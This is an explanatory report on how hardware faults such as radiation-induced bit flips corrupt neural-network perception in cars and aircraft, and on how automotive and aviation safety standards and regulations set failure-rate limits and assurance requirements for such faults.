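# Hardware fault tolerance of neural networks in cars and aircraft: evidence and safety arguments

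## What does a hardware fault do inside a neural network?

Hardware fault tolerance is the ability of a computing system to keep working safely when its electronics store or compute a wrong value. Cars, and increasingly aircraft, use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, and each image requires a very large number of arithmetic operations. Rech (2022) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications* that the chips performing these operations are typically commercial parts first designed for gaming or high-performance computing. Most wrong values are lost in later arithmetic and don't affect the result, but a few cause the network to misidentify an object, such as a truck.

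### From pixels to labels and boxes

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more per pixel. A neural network transforms this grid in stages called layers. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, the chip lays a small grid of stored numbers (the weights) over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. It then does the same with the next patch, using the same weights. Each total passes through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results, called activations, form a new grid that the next layer takes as input. Li, Hari and colleagues note in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* that every specialised neural-network chip performs this multiply-and-add operation.

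Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed once the network is in the vehicle. An image classifier outputs one score per class ("truck", "bird"), and the highest score determines the label. An object detector outputs many candidate boxes, each with a position, a class and a probability, and downstream software keeps those above a chosen threshold. In a moving car, the detector must process at least 40 frames a second, according to Rech, which leaves little time to repeat any computation.

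### Where faults come from

Radiation is the best-known cause of hardware faults. Cosmic rays strike molecules in the atmosphere and produce secondary particles, including neutrons. A neutron that hits an atom in a chip can release enough electric charge to flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021) warns that such events are more likely at high altitudes and polar latitudes, and that shrinking circuits have made aircraft electronics more susceptible. Airbus cited solar radiation when it recalled A320-family jets in late 2025.

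Alpha particles do similar damage, but they come from traces of radioactive material in the chip's own package. Embedded Computing Design's *A tutorial in radiation-induced single event upsets* lists solder bumps, bonding wires and ceramic packages among the sources. Rauch's *terrestrial radiation induced soft errors in integrated circuits* recounts how engineers learned of the problem. An Intel memory chip introduced in 1974 kept failing at random, and in 1978 May and Woods of Intel traced the failures to uranium and thorium in the package lid.

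Other causes are electrical. When a circuit suddenly draws more current, its supply voltage can drop briefly (voltage droop), delaying signals so that the chip captures the wrong value. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of small accelerators for use outside data centres, lists voltage noise, timing violations and electromagnetic interference alongside radiation. Transistors also wear out with age.

Some chips also leave the factory defective. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that manufacturing tests missed, against an industry expectation of 100 to 500 or less, and that about 1,000 per million silently corrupt results. Among the processors known to be bad, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or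 about one every 1,200 hours, far above the rate from radiation. Applying these data-centre figures to automotive chips would require evidence, but they do weaken the assumption that a chip that passed its factory tests is sound.

Radiation and voltage droop mostly cause soft errors, which corrupt a value without damaging the hardware. Writing the correct value back removes the error. Wear and manufacturing defects can cause permanent faults, which engineers often model as a bit stuck at 0 or 1. A permanent fault may cause errors only some of the time. A stuck bit has no effect while the correct value matches it, and Mitra and colleagues found that whether a defective chip fails on a given program can depend on voltage, temperature and internal state.

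The effect of a fault also depends on which value it hits. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) separates weight faults from neuron faults, which are called activation faults here. A weight fault corrupts a stored parameter and affects every image until the system reloads the weights, so it could persist for the rest of the drive. An activation fault corrupts an intermediate result that the next image overwrites. At 40 frames a second, a single activation fault spoils at most one frame, or 25 milliseconds of vision. A permanent fault in the arithmetic circuits can corrupt new activations in frame after frame, and reloading the weights does not help.

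### One flipped bit, worked through

The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. In 32-bit floating point, a standard format for fractional numbers, one bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent *e* and 23 hold a fraction *f* between 0 and 1. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *f*).

The weight 0.5 has sign 0, exponent 126 (01111110 in binary) and fraction 0, which gives 2^(−1). The table shows how flipping a single bit changes the weight.

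| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit (1 to 0) | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^128. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same exponent field, and works out how flips in each field change a number. A flip in the fraction changes the number by at most half its size, and a sign flip by exactly twice its size. Only exponent flips from 0 to 1 can produce enormous values, since exponent flips from 1 to 0 shrink the number.

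Most trained weights are close to zero. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and a fault that flips this bit to 1 can make a small weight very large. When Geissler and colleagues injected single weight faults into three image classifiers, almost every resulting misclassification came from that bit. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) notes that the same flip turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity and a weight between 1 and 2 into NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result).

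Many vehicle chips store weights as 8-bit integers instead. The integer is a number of steps, and a scale factor sets the step size. In two's complement, the usual encoding, the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so flipping one bit changes the weight by at most 128 steps. With a step of 1/128, the weight 0.5 is stored as 64. The largest change comes from flipping the −128 bit, which makes the integer −64 and the weight −0.5. The smallest comes from flipping the 1 bit, which makes the integer 65 and the weight about 0.508.

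Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, turn this comparison into a formula. Suppose each bit of a *B*-bit integer weight flips independently with a small probability *p*, and the inputs to one artificial neuron are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The expected squared error in the neuron's total is then roughly

*p* × (4^*B* − 1)/3 × (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …).

For 8 bits, the middle factor is 21,845, and the top bit alone accounts for three quarters of it. Floating point has no comparably small limit. For the weight 0.5, the top exponent bit contributes about 3 × 10^76, far more than all the other bits combined, so the average error reflects that one rare, catastrophic flip and gives almost no information about a typical one.

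Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes attacks on stored weights with electromagnetic pulses. After one pulse, a block of floating-point weights that had ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 spanned nearly the whole range of the format, about ±3.4 × 10^38. Weights stored as 8-bit integers cannot change that much, because flipping one bit moves them by at most 128 steps, although that can be as large as the largest weight in the layer. This limit applies only to the stored weights. Chips commonly add up 8-bit products in 32-bit integers, where flipping a high bit changes the sum by far more than 128, and a fault can also corrupt the stored scale factor.

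### Masked, silent or detected

Suppose the weight of 1.7 × 10^38 is in an early layer. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) observes that the fault has no effect where the weight multiplies an activation of zero, because the product is also zero. Zeros are common because ReLU produces them. Where the activation is 0.8, the product is about 1.4 × 10^38, so large that the other terms in the sum no longer matter. ReLU has no upper limit, so it passes the total to the next layer, which multiplies it by its own weights. Some of the resulting totals are hugely negative, and ReLU resets them to zero, but others are hugely positive and continue through the network. Because the chip applies the same weights across the whole image, the damage appears at many positions at once.

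Most faults are masked, meaning they don't alter the network's final answer. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for satellite image processing, reports injecting 100,000 faults per test scenario, the great majority of which had no effect. Li and colleagues collected estimates from several studies of how often a low-level transient error reaches a network's output, and the numerical estimates range from about 0.1% to 1.6%. The studies used different networks, number formats and injection points, so these figures can't be used to rank the networks.

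Silent data corruption occurs when a fault changes the network's answer and nothing signals an error. In a small demonstration, Geissler and colleagues injected a large weight fault into the first layer of a digit classifier, which then read a handwritten 0 as a 7. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem in driving with a car's network that labels a truck as a bird. An object detector's errors vary in severity, so Rech divides silent corruptions into tolerable and critical ones. A bounding box that shifts by a few millimetres is tolerable, while missing an object or detecting an elephant that is not there is critical.

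The remaining outcome is a detected uncorrectable error. If the activation under the corrupted weight is 2 or more, the product exceeds the largest number the format can hold and becomes infinity. Infinity minus infinity, or infinity times zero, gives NaN, and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. Software can spot these values easily, but it cannot recover the right answer from them. Geissler and colleagues treat such errors as a loss of availability and not of safety, on the assumption that the vehicle can rerun the computation or fall back on another system. The assumption carries weight, because a NaN that no software looks for is just another silent corruption. (Memory with error-correcting codes adds a happier case, in which the hardware repairs the bit before the network uses it.)

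Average accuracy can hide large differences between runs at the same error rate. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and repeated each test 100 times. With one bit flipped in every hundred million, most runs stayed reasonably accurate, but in some, accuracy fell towards zero. Language models broke down at error rates a hundred to a thousand times lower than ResNet-50 did.

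Treating a hardware fault as a single flipped bit is a simplification. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent stuck-at faults in the logic of an NVIDIA data-centre processor, using 63 small arithmetic programs. About half of the corrupted values had become zero. Of the ordinary bit-flip corruptions, fewer than 40% involved a single bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. Infinities and NaNs made up only 1% of corruptions, so checking for those alone would miss nearly all of them. Range supervision, which compares values with bounds recorded in fault-free runs, can detect more, but a value wrongly set to zero will often lie within those bounds.

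This is partly reassuring, because the bits that do the most damage when flipped are the least affected. But faults in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the processor's main computing blocks, and no single-flip experiment reproduces this. Rech similarly notes that one fault in the scheduler, the circuit that hands out work, can disturb thousands of parallel operations. Bacellar and colleagues therefore call their model of independent flips a first-order abstraction. It suits isolated upsets in memory much better than damaged logic.

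### Rates, coverage and the safety case

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so a part rated at 100 FIT would fail about 40 times a year across the fleet. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, sets its FIT limits according to a grade called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

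The glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* gives the standard's definition of diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. If a memory has dangerous faults at a rate of 100 FIT and its error-correcting code handles 90% of them, coverage is 90% and 10 FIT remain. Natural masking does not count toward coverage, because no safety mechanism is involved when a fault's effect happens to disappear in the arithmetic.

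A safety case is an argument that uses such numbers to support a claim about a stated use, for example that hardware faults will not make this car's camera system miss pedestrians more often than an agreed rate. It breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states the assumptions, so that an independent assessor can look for the weak step. An accuracy figure from a fault-injection experiment can be evidence in a safety case, but it is not enough by itself because it doesn't show how often faults occur, whether the injected faults resemble real ones or what the vehicle does with a wrong answer.

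### A fault is not an ordinary mistake

A hardware fault makes the chip compute something other than the network its designers trained. A network also makes errors on perfect hardware, because of limits in what it learned. For example, it may miss a cyclist in fog because its training images contained little fog, even though the chip did every multiplication correctly.

The standards reflect this division. The vocabulary part of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. The sources of risk it lists include random hardware failures and systematic failures, which come from flaws in design or production. The first edition also stated that the standard did not address a system's nominal performance. ISO deleted that sentence from the second edition but kept the restriction to malfunctions. Errors that arise while everything works as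 designed fall mainly under a companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

Experimenters isolate the effect of a fault by comparing each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same network on the same image. Li and colleagues record a silent corruption whenever the top label changes, even if the original label was wrong. Geissler and colleagues count only images that the fault-free network classified correctly, so their rate measures how often a fault turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

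Soft errors are harder to identify after a real incident. If engineers feed the recorded image to a healthy chip, an ordinary mistake will normally recur and a soft error will not, but a soft error leaves no damage to find. According to EASA, the usual result in aviation is that the crew reports a malfunction, the retest cannot reproduce it, and the technical log reads "no fault found".

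## What do car safety standards require for hardware faults?

ISO 26262 limits how often random hardware failures may cause a hazard, such as a car failing to brake. It has no rule about how much accuracy a neural network may lose when a bit flips. Engineers therefore start from the hazard and work back to the chip.

### From a hazard to an ASIL

The analysis begins with an "item", the standard's term for a complete vehicle function such as automatic emergency braking. An item includes at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, as Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Engineers list the ways the item could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction could hurt someone. They then score each combination on three scales:

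- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries);
- exposure to the situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently);
- controllability by an average driver, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The sum of the three scores gives the ASIL. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, means QM (quality management), for which normal engineering practice is enough. This shortcut matches every cell of the full lookup table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026).

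Suppose a braking function fails to react to a pedestrian in town, with scores of S3 and E4. If an attentive driver could easily brake (C1), the total is 8 and the hazard gets ASIL B. If nobody is supervising the car (C3), the total is 10 and the hazard gets ASIL D. The same camera, chip and network can therefore have to meet very different requirements in two cars. Schildbach expects most safety goals of highly automated vehicles to get high ASILs because the person on board may be unable to drive at all.

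Each hazardous event leads to a safety goal, such as "brake for pedestrians in the vehicle's path". Every requirement and component that serves the goal inherits its ASIL, and a component that serves several goals takes the highest of their ASILs. Under certain conditions, engineers can split an ASIL between independent redundant channels.

### Three limits on hardware failures

The numerical hardware targets start at ASIL B. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) shows which faults they cover, using an electric power-steering system as an example. A driver chip switches current to the steering motor, and if the chip passes too much current, the car can steer without any command. Without protection, this would be a single-point fault, meaning one that violates the safety goal by itself. The design therefore includes sensors that measure the motor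 current and a relay that cuts the power if the current is implausibly high.

The driver chip's failure rate is 28 FIT and the check has an estimated diagnostic coverage of 90%, so the check misses faults at a rate of 2.8 FIT. The standard calls these residual faults. The faults that make up the other 25.2 FIT cause harm only if the check has already broken, for instance because the relay is stuck. A stuck relay is a latent fault because it has no effect of its own and could go unnoticed for a long time. The example design tests the relay at every start-up to expose such faults.

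The single-point fault metric measures how much of the safety-related hardware's failure rate is neither single-point nor residual. With λ for a failure rate, it is

1 − (λ_single-point + λ_residual) / λ_total.

Taken alone, the steering driver chip would score 1 − 2.8/28, or 90%. Faults that cannot violate the safety goal raise this score, although they do not increase diagnostic coverage. Masking inside a neural network could therefore raise the score in principle, but only if the manufacturer shows that the masked faults are harmless. This is hard to show for a weight fault that has no effect on one image but makes the network miss a cyclist in the next.

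The latent fault metric looks at the failures that remain after removing single-point and residual faults, and gives the share that does not stay hidden:

1 − λ_latent / (λ_total − λ_single-point − λ_residual).

The third measure is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF). According to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018), the second edition defines it as the average probability of failure per hour over the item's operational lifetime. In the fault-tree method, engineers calculate the probability that hardware failures violate the safety goal at some point in the vehicle's life, then divide by the length of that life. Over a typical life of 9,500 operating hours, a rate of 10 FIT means that about one vehicle in 10,500 would experience such a violation.

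The chipmaker Infineon lists the targets from the 2018 edition in *AURIX™ MCU*.

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | under 100 FIT | under 100 FIT | under 10 FIT |

The commonly quoted figures for ASIL D are correct, but the standard presents them as one possible source for a project's own targets. It also allows manufacturers to evaluate each cause of a violation separately instead of calculating the PMHF. The first edition required the PMHF target at ASIL C and D but only recommended it at ASIL B.

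A design needs to meet the ratios as well as the rate because either one alone can miss a problem. A large chip with 5,000 FIT of dangerous faults and 99% coverage would satisfy the single-point metric for ASIL D, yet its residual faults alone would come to 50 FIT, five times the PMHF limit. The PMHF, in turn, can miss latent faults. If the steering relay failed at 100 FIT and nobody ever tested it, the chance of the relay failing first and the driver chip second would add only about 0.01 FIT to the PMHF, but the untested relay would lower the latent fault metric.

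These calculations are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* warns that failure data for electronic parts vary widely and that analysts tend to treat correlated events as independent. It describes the result as a record of the analyst's best understanding, not a proof of safety.

### Who gets the 10 FIT?

The 10 FIT limit applies to a safety goal, and every part whose failure can violate that goal counts toward it. In the steering example, the fault tree includes the speed, torque and position sensors, the microcontroller, the relay and the driver chip. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) likewise applies the ASIL D limit to a complete vehicle-guidance system and compares several ways of distributing its functions across different hardware. Research papers on neural-network chips often misread the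 limit by comparing one chip's failure rate with the whole 10 FIT.

Some summaries can be misread as allowing each component the full 10 FIT. Schildbach writes of 10 FIT for ASIL D "components", but then describes a control unit whose safety manual lists 3 FIT, leaving the rest of the budget for other hardware. According to the summary of ISO (2018), the standard's hardware part covers how to allocate the PMHF as well as how to calculate it.

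The perception chip has no fixed share of the 10 FIT budget. If the control unit takes 3 FIT, the remaining 7 FIT must cover the camera, the perception chip and its memory, the power supply, the wiring and the brakes. If the manufacturer allocates 2 FIT to the perception chip, the chip could have up to 200 FIT of dangerous faults before any protection with 99% diagnostic coverage, but only 20 FIT with 90% coverage. Allocating the whole 10 FIT to the chip would raise both limits fivefold. A chip with more than 10 FIT of dangerous faults after protection can therefore be ruled out, but one below 10 FIT may still exceed its share. Converting that share into a limit per inference also requires the frame rate.

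Existing parts can also qualify as "proven in use" if their incident rate in the field is low enough. Schildbach says the rate must stay below 1 FIT for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. A million cars each driving 400 hours a year would take two and a half years to accumulate a billion hours, and a single incident in that time would put the part at the ASIL D limit. Soft errors make such a record hard to trust because they leave no damage and may never be counted.

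Detecting a fault is also not always enough to keep a car safe. ISO 26262 was developed around functions that can switch themselves off and leave the driver with an ordinary car. Schildbach objects that an automated vehicle has to keep operating after a fault. This objection affects Geissler and colleagues' assumption that a detected uncorrectable error reduces availability but not safety. In a driverless car at motorway speed, losing the perception system is itself a hazard, so the fault tree must also include the fallback. The second edition of the standard added material on availability for this reason.

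### Malfunctions, weak functions and AI errors

All three metrics concern random hardware failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that safety standards set no target failure probability for software because software fails systematically, meaning that the same flaw produces the same wrong result whenever the conditions recur. A trained network running on a fault-free chip also fails systematically. If it misses one pedestrian in a thousand, those misses don't count toward the FIT budget. They fall under the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, which also covers dangers from situations the designers overlooked.

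ISO published a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to publish than a full standard and less settled. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. A hardware fault in a neural network therefore falls within the scope of both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

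*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI model, including its weights, and ISO 26262 to the complete vehicle function, all non-AI elements, and conventional pre- and post-processing. A flipped bit in a weight is on the boundary between the two standards, because the memory cell is ordinary hardware but the value stored in it is part of the model. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had argued that a random change to a neuron's connection during operation is a conventional platform fault, not one specific to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 is close to that view. Its introduction assigns AI malfunctions to adapted clauses of ISO 26262 and describes the standard's own safety analysis as focused on insufficiencies. The three metrics therefore remain the main numerical test for random hardware faults,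 and ISO/PAS 8800 mostly adds the safety argument around them.

ISO's introduction to the document says that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building an assurance argument, or safety case, for each project. Clause 8 is devoted to this argument and covers its context and the categories of evidence. It has separate subclauses on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments and on evaluating the result. A later clause provides for periodic re-evaluation once the vehicles are on the road.

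*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* proposes deriving a target failure probability for a learned component from a fault tree of the whole safety function. If that target is much weaker than the values that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard behind ISO 26262, sets for safety functions, the developers should also argue qualitatively that they avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable. Hardware failure rates need similar support. A figure of 2 FIT is credible only if the fault model, the coverage estimate and the assumption of independence behind it are sound, and an assessor has to judge these by reasoning as well as by measurement.

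A system can be designed so that some of the safety requirements fall on a component other than the neural network. Skoglund and colleagues examine a network that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. A simple conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate, so the strict requirements can apply to the monitor instead. If the monitor cannot handle every way the network can fail, the network keeps part of the safety requirement. A pedestrian detector is harder to monitor this way because checking whether someone is in the road usually takes a second perception system.

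### AI components with no ASIL

A QM component has no hardware targets. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that AI components with this rating can still create hazards. They note that many parts that support camera perception, including image preprocessing units and embedded AI accelerators, have a QM rating.

The paper's example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature where it cannot work safely. Under ISO 26262, the paper scores this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and gives QM. It also argues that the driver remains responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. ISO 21448 ignores exposure at this step and calls for a residual-risk assessment whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, as they are here. The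 paper does not measure the risk but assumes that it exceeds the acceptable level. The example therefore shows that a QM rating can hide a hazard, but not how often this happens.

The argument concerns network errors on working hardware, but it extends to hardware faults. A corrupted value in a QM accelerator could cause the same false motorway detection, and no FIT limit would apply. The rating depends on the driver noticing the error and reacting, which is less certain once the car has signalled that hands-free driving is available.

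The paper's example of a SOTIF criterion is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, that is one event per 10,000 hours, or 100,000 FIT, which is 10,000 times the ASIL D hardware limit. The two figures measure different things, since leaving the permitted road type need not cause a crash. Still, a manufacturer could comfortably meet the hardware limit while most of the risk comes from the network's ordinary mistakes.

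### The editions in force in December 2026

The latest published edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of the third edition's hardware part opened on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), so voting runs into January 2027. The draft still covers the hardware architectural metrics and the evaluation of safety-goal violations from random hardware failures. It exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition is published, so cars designed to the 2018 edition will remain on sale for years.

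In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL expected the new version to be published in 2027. UL listed planned changes to the software part to cover machine learning, guidance on training data, alignment with ISO/PAS 8800 and more material on systems that must keep working after a failure. The plans also include predictive maintenance (detecting wear in electronics and estimating their remaining life), which the 2018 edition does not discuss explicitly. ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

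### Type approval

ISO standards are not laws. Schildbach explains that ISO 26262 matters in court mainly as a description of the current state of technology, which can help a manufacturer defend itself against a liability claim. Separately, in the European Union and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the car can be sold.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that grant type approvals, and a parallel global technical regulation is for countries with other systems, such as the United States. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July 2026, and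 the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold.

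For hardware faults, the emphasis is on how the vehicle responds. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a June proposal to amend the global regulation, calls for a description of how an automated driving feature reacts to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems or removal of the automated function. It does not call for a failure rate at this point. A manufacturer would probably still use the ISO 26262 metrics as evidence, because a description of a fallback does not show how often the car will need it or whether the fault will be detected in time.

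The EU's AI Act leaves vehicle approval largely to sector rules, and the EU already has binding ones for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets separate requirements for driving under failure scenarios, for the manoeuvre that brings a car to a safe stop, and for functional and operational safety. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026. The manufacturer must now make arrangements with its suppliers and other partners so that its safety management system meets the rules across development, production and use. For a perception system, these partners can include the companies that supply the chip and the trained network.

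The amendment also made large-scale sales possible. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year under the EU's small-series scheme. The Commission lifted that limit first for automated valet parking, in which cars drive themselves through a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. Such a car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path, and the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for the tests. The car must also go directly to a safe stopped state when it sustains "recognised damage". Silent data corruption would not trigger that stop because it goes undetected.

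## What do aviation authorities require for hardware faults?

Aviation authorities base their requirements for electronics on the harm that a failure could cause, as ISO 26262 does. Their strictest limit on failure rates is a tenth of the strictest one for cars. Unlike ISO 26262, they also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets these requirements in Europe, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies very similar ones.

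### Severity, probability and assurance levels

Engineers list the "failure conditions" of each aircraft function, meaning the ways it could fail and the effects of each on the aircraft and the people on board. The more severe the effects, the lower the maximum average probability allowed for that failure condition. The table gives the usual limits for large airliners.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Limit in FIT | Design assurance level |
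|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^−9 | 1 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 10^−7 | 100 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10^−5 | 10,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 10^−3 | 1,000,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | No limit | E |

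The 10^−9 figure comes from accident history. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The guidance on the rule assumes, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing this rate among 100 conditions leaves one per billion hours for each. In a fleet of 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a condition at this limit would occur about once every 33 years.

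The ban on single failures limits what diagnostic coverage can achieve. Suppose a chip could crash the vehicle by computing one wrong value, and its checks catch 99% of such faults. In a car, the remaining 1% are residual faults, which ISO 26262 tolerates if their rate is low enough. In an airliner, each of them is a catastrophic single failure, so the design needs a second, independent means of stopping it. A shared power supply or a shared design flaw could disable both protections at once, which would be a common-cause failure.

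The design assurance level in the last column grades how rigorously a component was developed. Authorities set no failure rate for design errors, which are systematic, and instead ask for stricter processes and more evidence as the severity rises. Level A therefore means that the makers developed the component under the strictest process, not that it has a failure rate of 1 FIT. A separate calculation has to cover random hardware failures.

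The level also depends on the architecture. If a catastrophe requires two independent components to fail, the industry guidelines for aircraft systems (ARP4754A, or ED-79A in Europe) allow developers to build one at level A and the other at level C, or both at level B. This option is attractive for neural networks because level A evidence for a network would be hard to produce. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) examines how to assign levels to a network and the components around it. The report comes from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software developer, and its main example is a camera system that detects other aircraft.

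The same network could receive very different levels depending on the aircraft. If the camera system only prompts a pilot who is also looking out of the window, missing another aircraft might count as a major failure, with a limit of 10,000 FIT. If an uncrewed passenger aircraft relies on the system to avoid collisions, the same failure could be catastrophic, with a limit of 1 FIT.

### Design rules for the chips

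DO-254 (ED-80 in Europe) is the standard for designing airborne electronic hardware. It describes a process in which developers write requirements, design the hardware to meet them, verify the result and control every later change. It guards against design errors, such as a logic circuit that gives the wrong result for a rare combination of inputs. It does not prevent faults caused by neutrons striking the hardware, and complying with it does not establish the hardware's failure rate.

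EASA's AMC 20-152A explains how to apply DO-254 to modern chips. An AMC, or acceptable means of compliance, is a method that EASA accepts in advance, although an applicant may propose another. Avionics companies can rarely inspect the internal design of the complex chips they buy, so the document's guidance on these chips concentrates on how the companies use them. They have to consider the chip's known defects, the failure modes of the functions they use and the risk that unused functions will interfere.

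AMC 20-193 covers multicore processors, in which several processing cores share memory and other resources. Two programs that never exchange data can still slow each other down by competing for the same memory. Applicants have to find these "interference channels" and show that every program still finishes on time. They also have to detect and contain failures inside the processor, if necessary with a safety net outside it. This last requirement is the most relevant to a perception network, because it covers faults that occur in flight as well as design errors.

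Graphics processors (GPUs), which run many neural networks, fit neither document well. According to EASA, an appendix to the CoDANN II report analyses whether GPUs can comply with AMC 20-152A and AMC 20-193 and what stands in the way. The first public version omitted the appendix for confidentiality, but the January 2024 version includes it. One difficulty is that thousands of small cores share caches, memory and a scheduler, so programs can interfere with each other in many more ways than on a four-core processor. Manufacturers also publish little about the scheduler, so applicants will struggle to list the ways it can fail.

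### Radiation at cruising altitude

EASA's memorandum *Single Event Effects (SEE) Caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2018), usually cited as CM-AS-004, sets out a method for analysing whether the effects of atmospheric radiation on aircraft equipment are acceptable. A single event effect is any disturbance or damage that one particle causes in a chip, and a single event upset is one that flips a bit. The memorandum covers aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. It clarifies EASA's approach to certification but does not create new legal requirements. For technical methods, EASA refers engineers to IEC 62396, a series of international specifications on radiation and avionics.

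This guidance is fairly recent. ATSB's *Single event effect general risk to avionics*, which Australian investigators wrote after a 2008 Airbus accident, records that there had been no specific certification requirements for single event effects. Designers also had no formal guidance until shortly before then.

*Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, reports that the radiation dose at airliner altitudes rose to nearly ten times its normal level during a solar storm on 11 and 12 November 2025, and that experts estimated aircraft memory could suffer around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte. If errors rise in proportion to dose, the normal rate is about 6 per hour per gigabyte.

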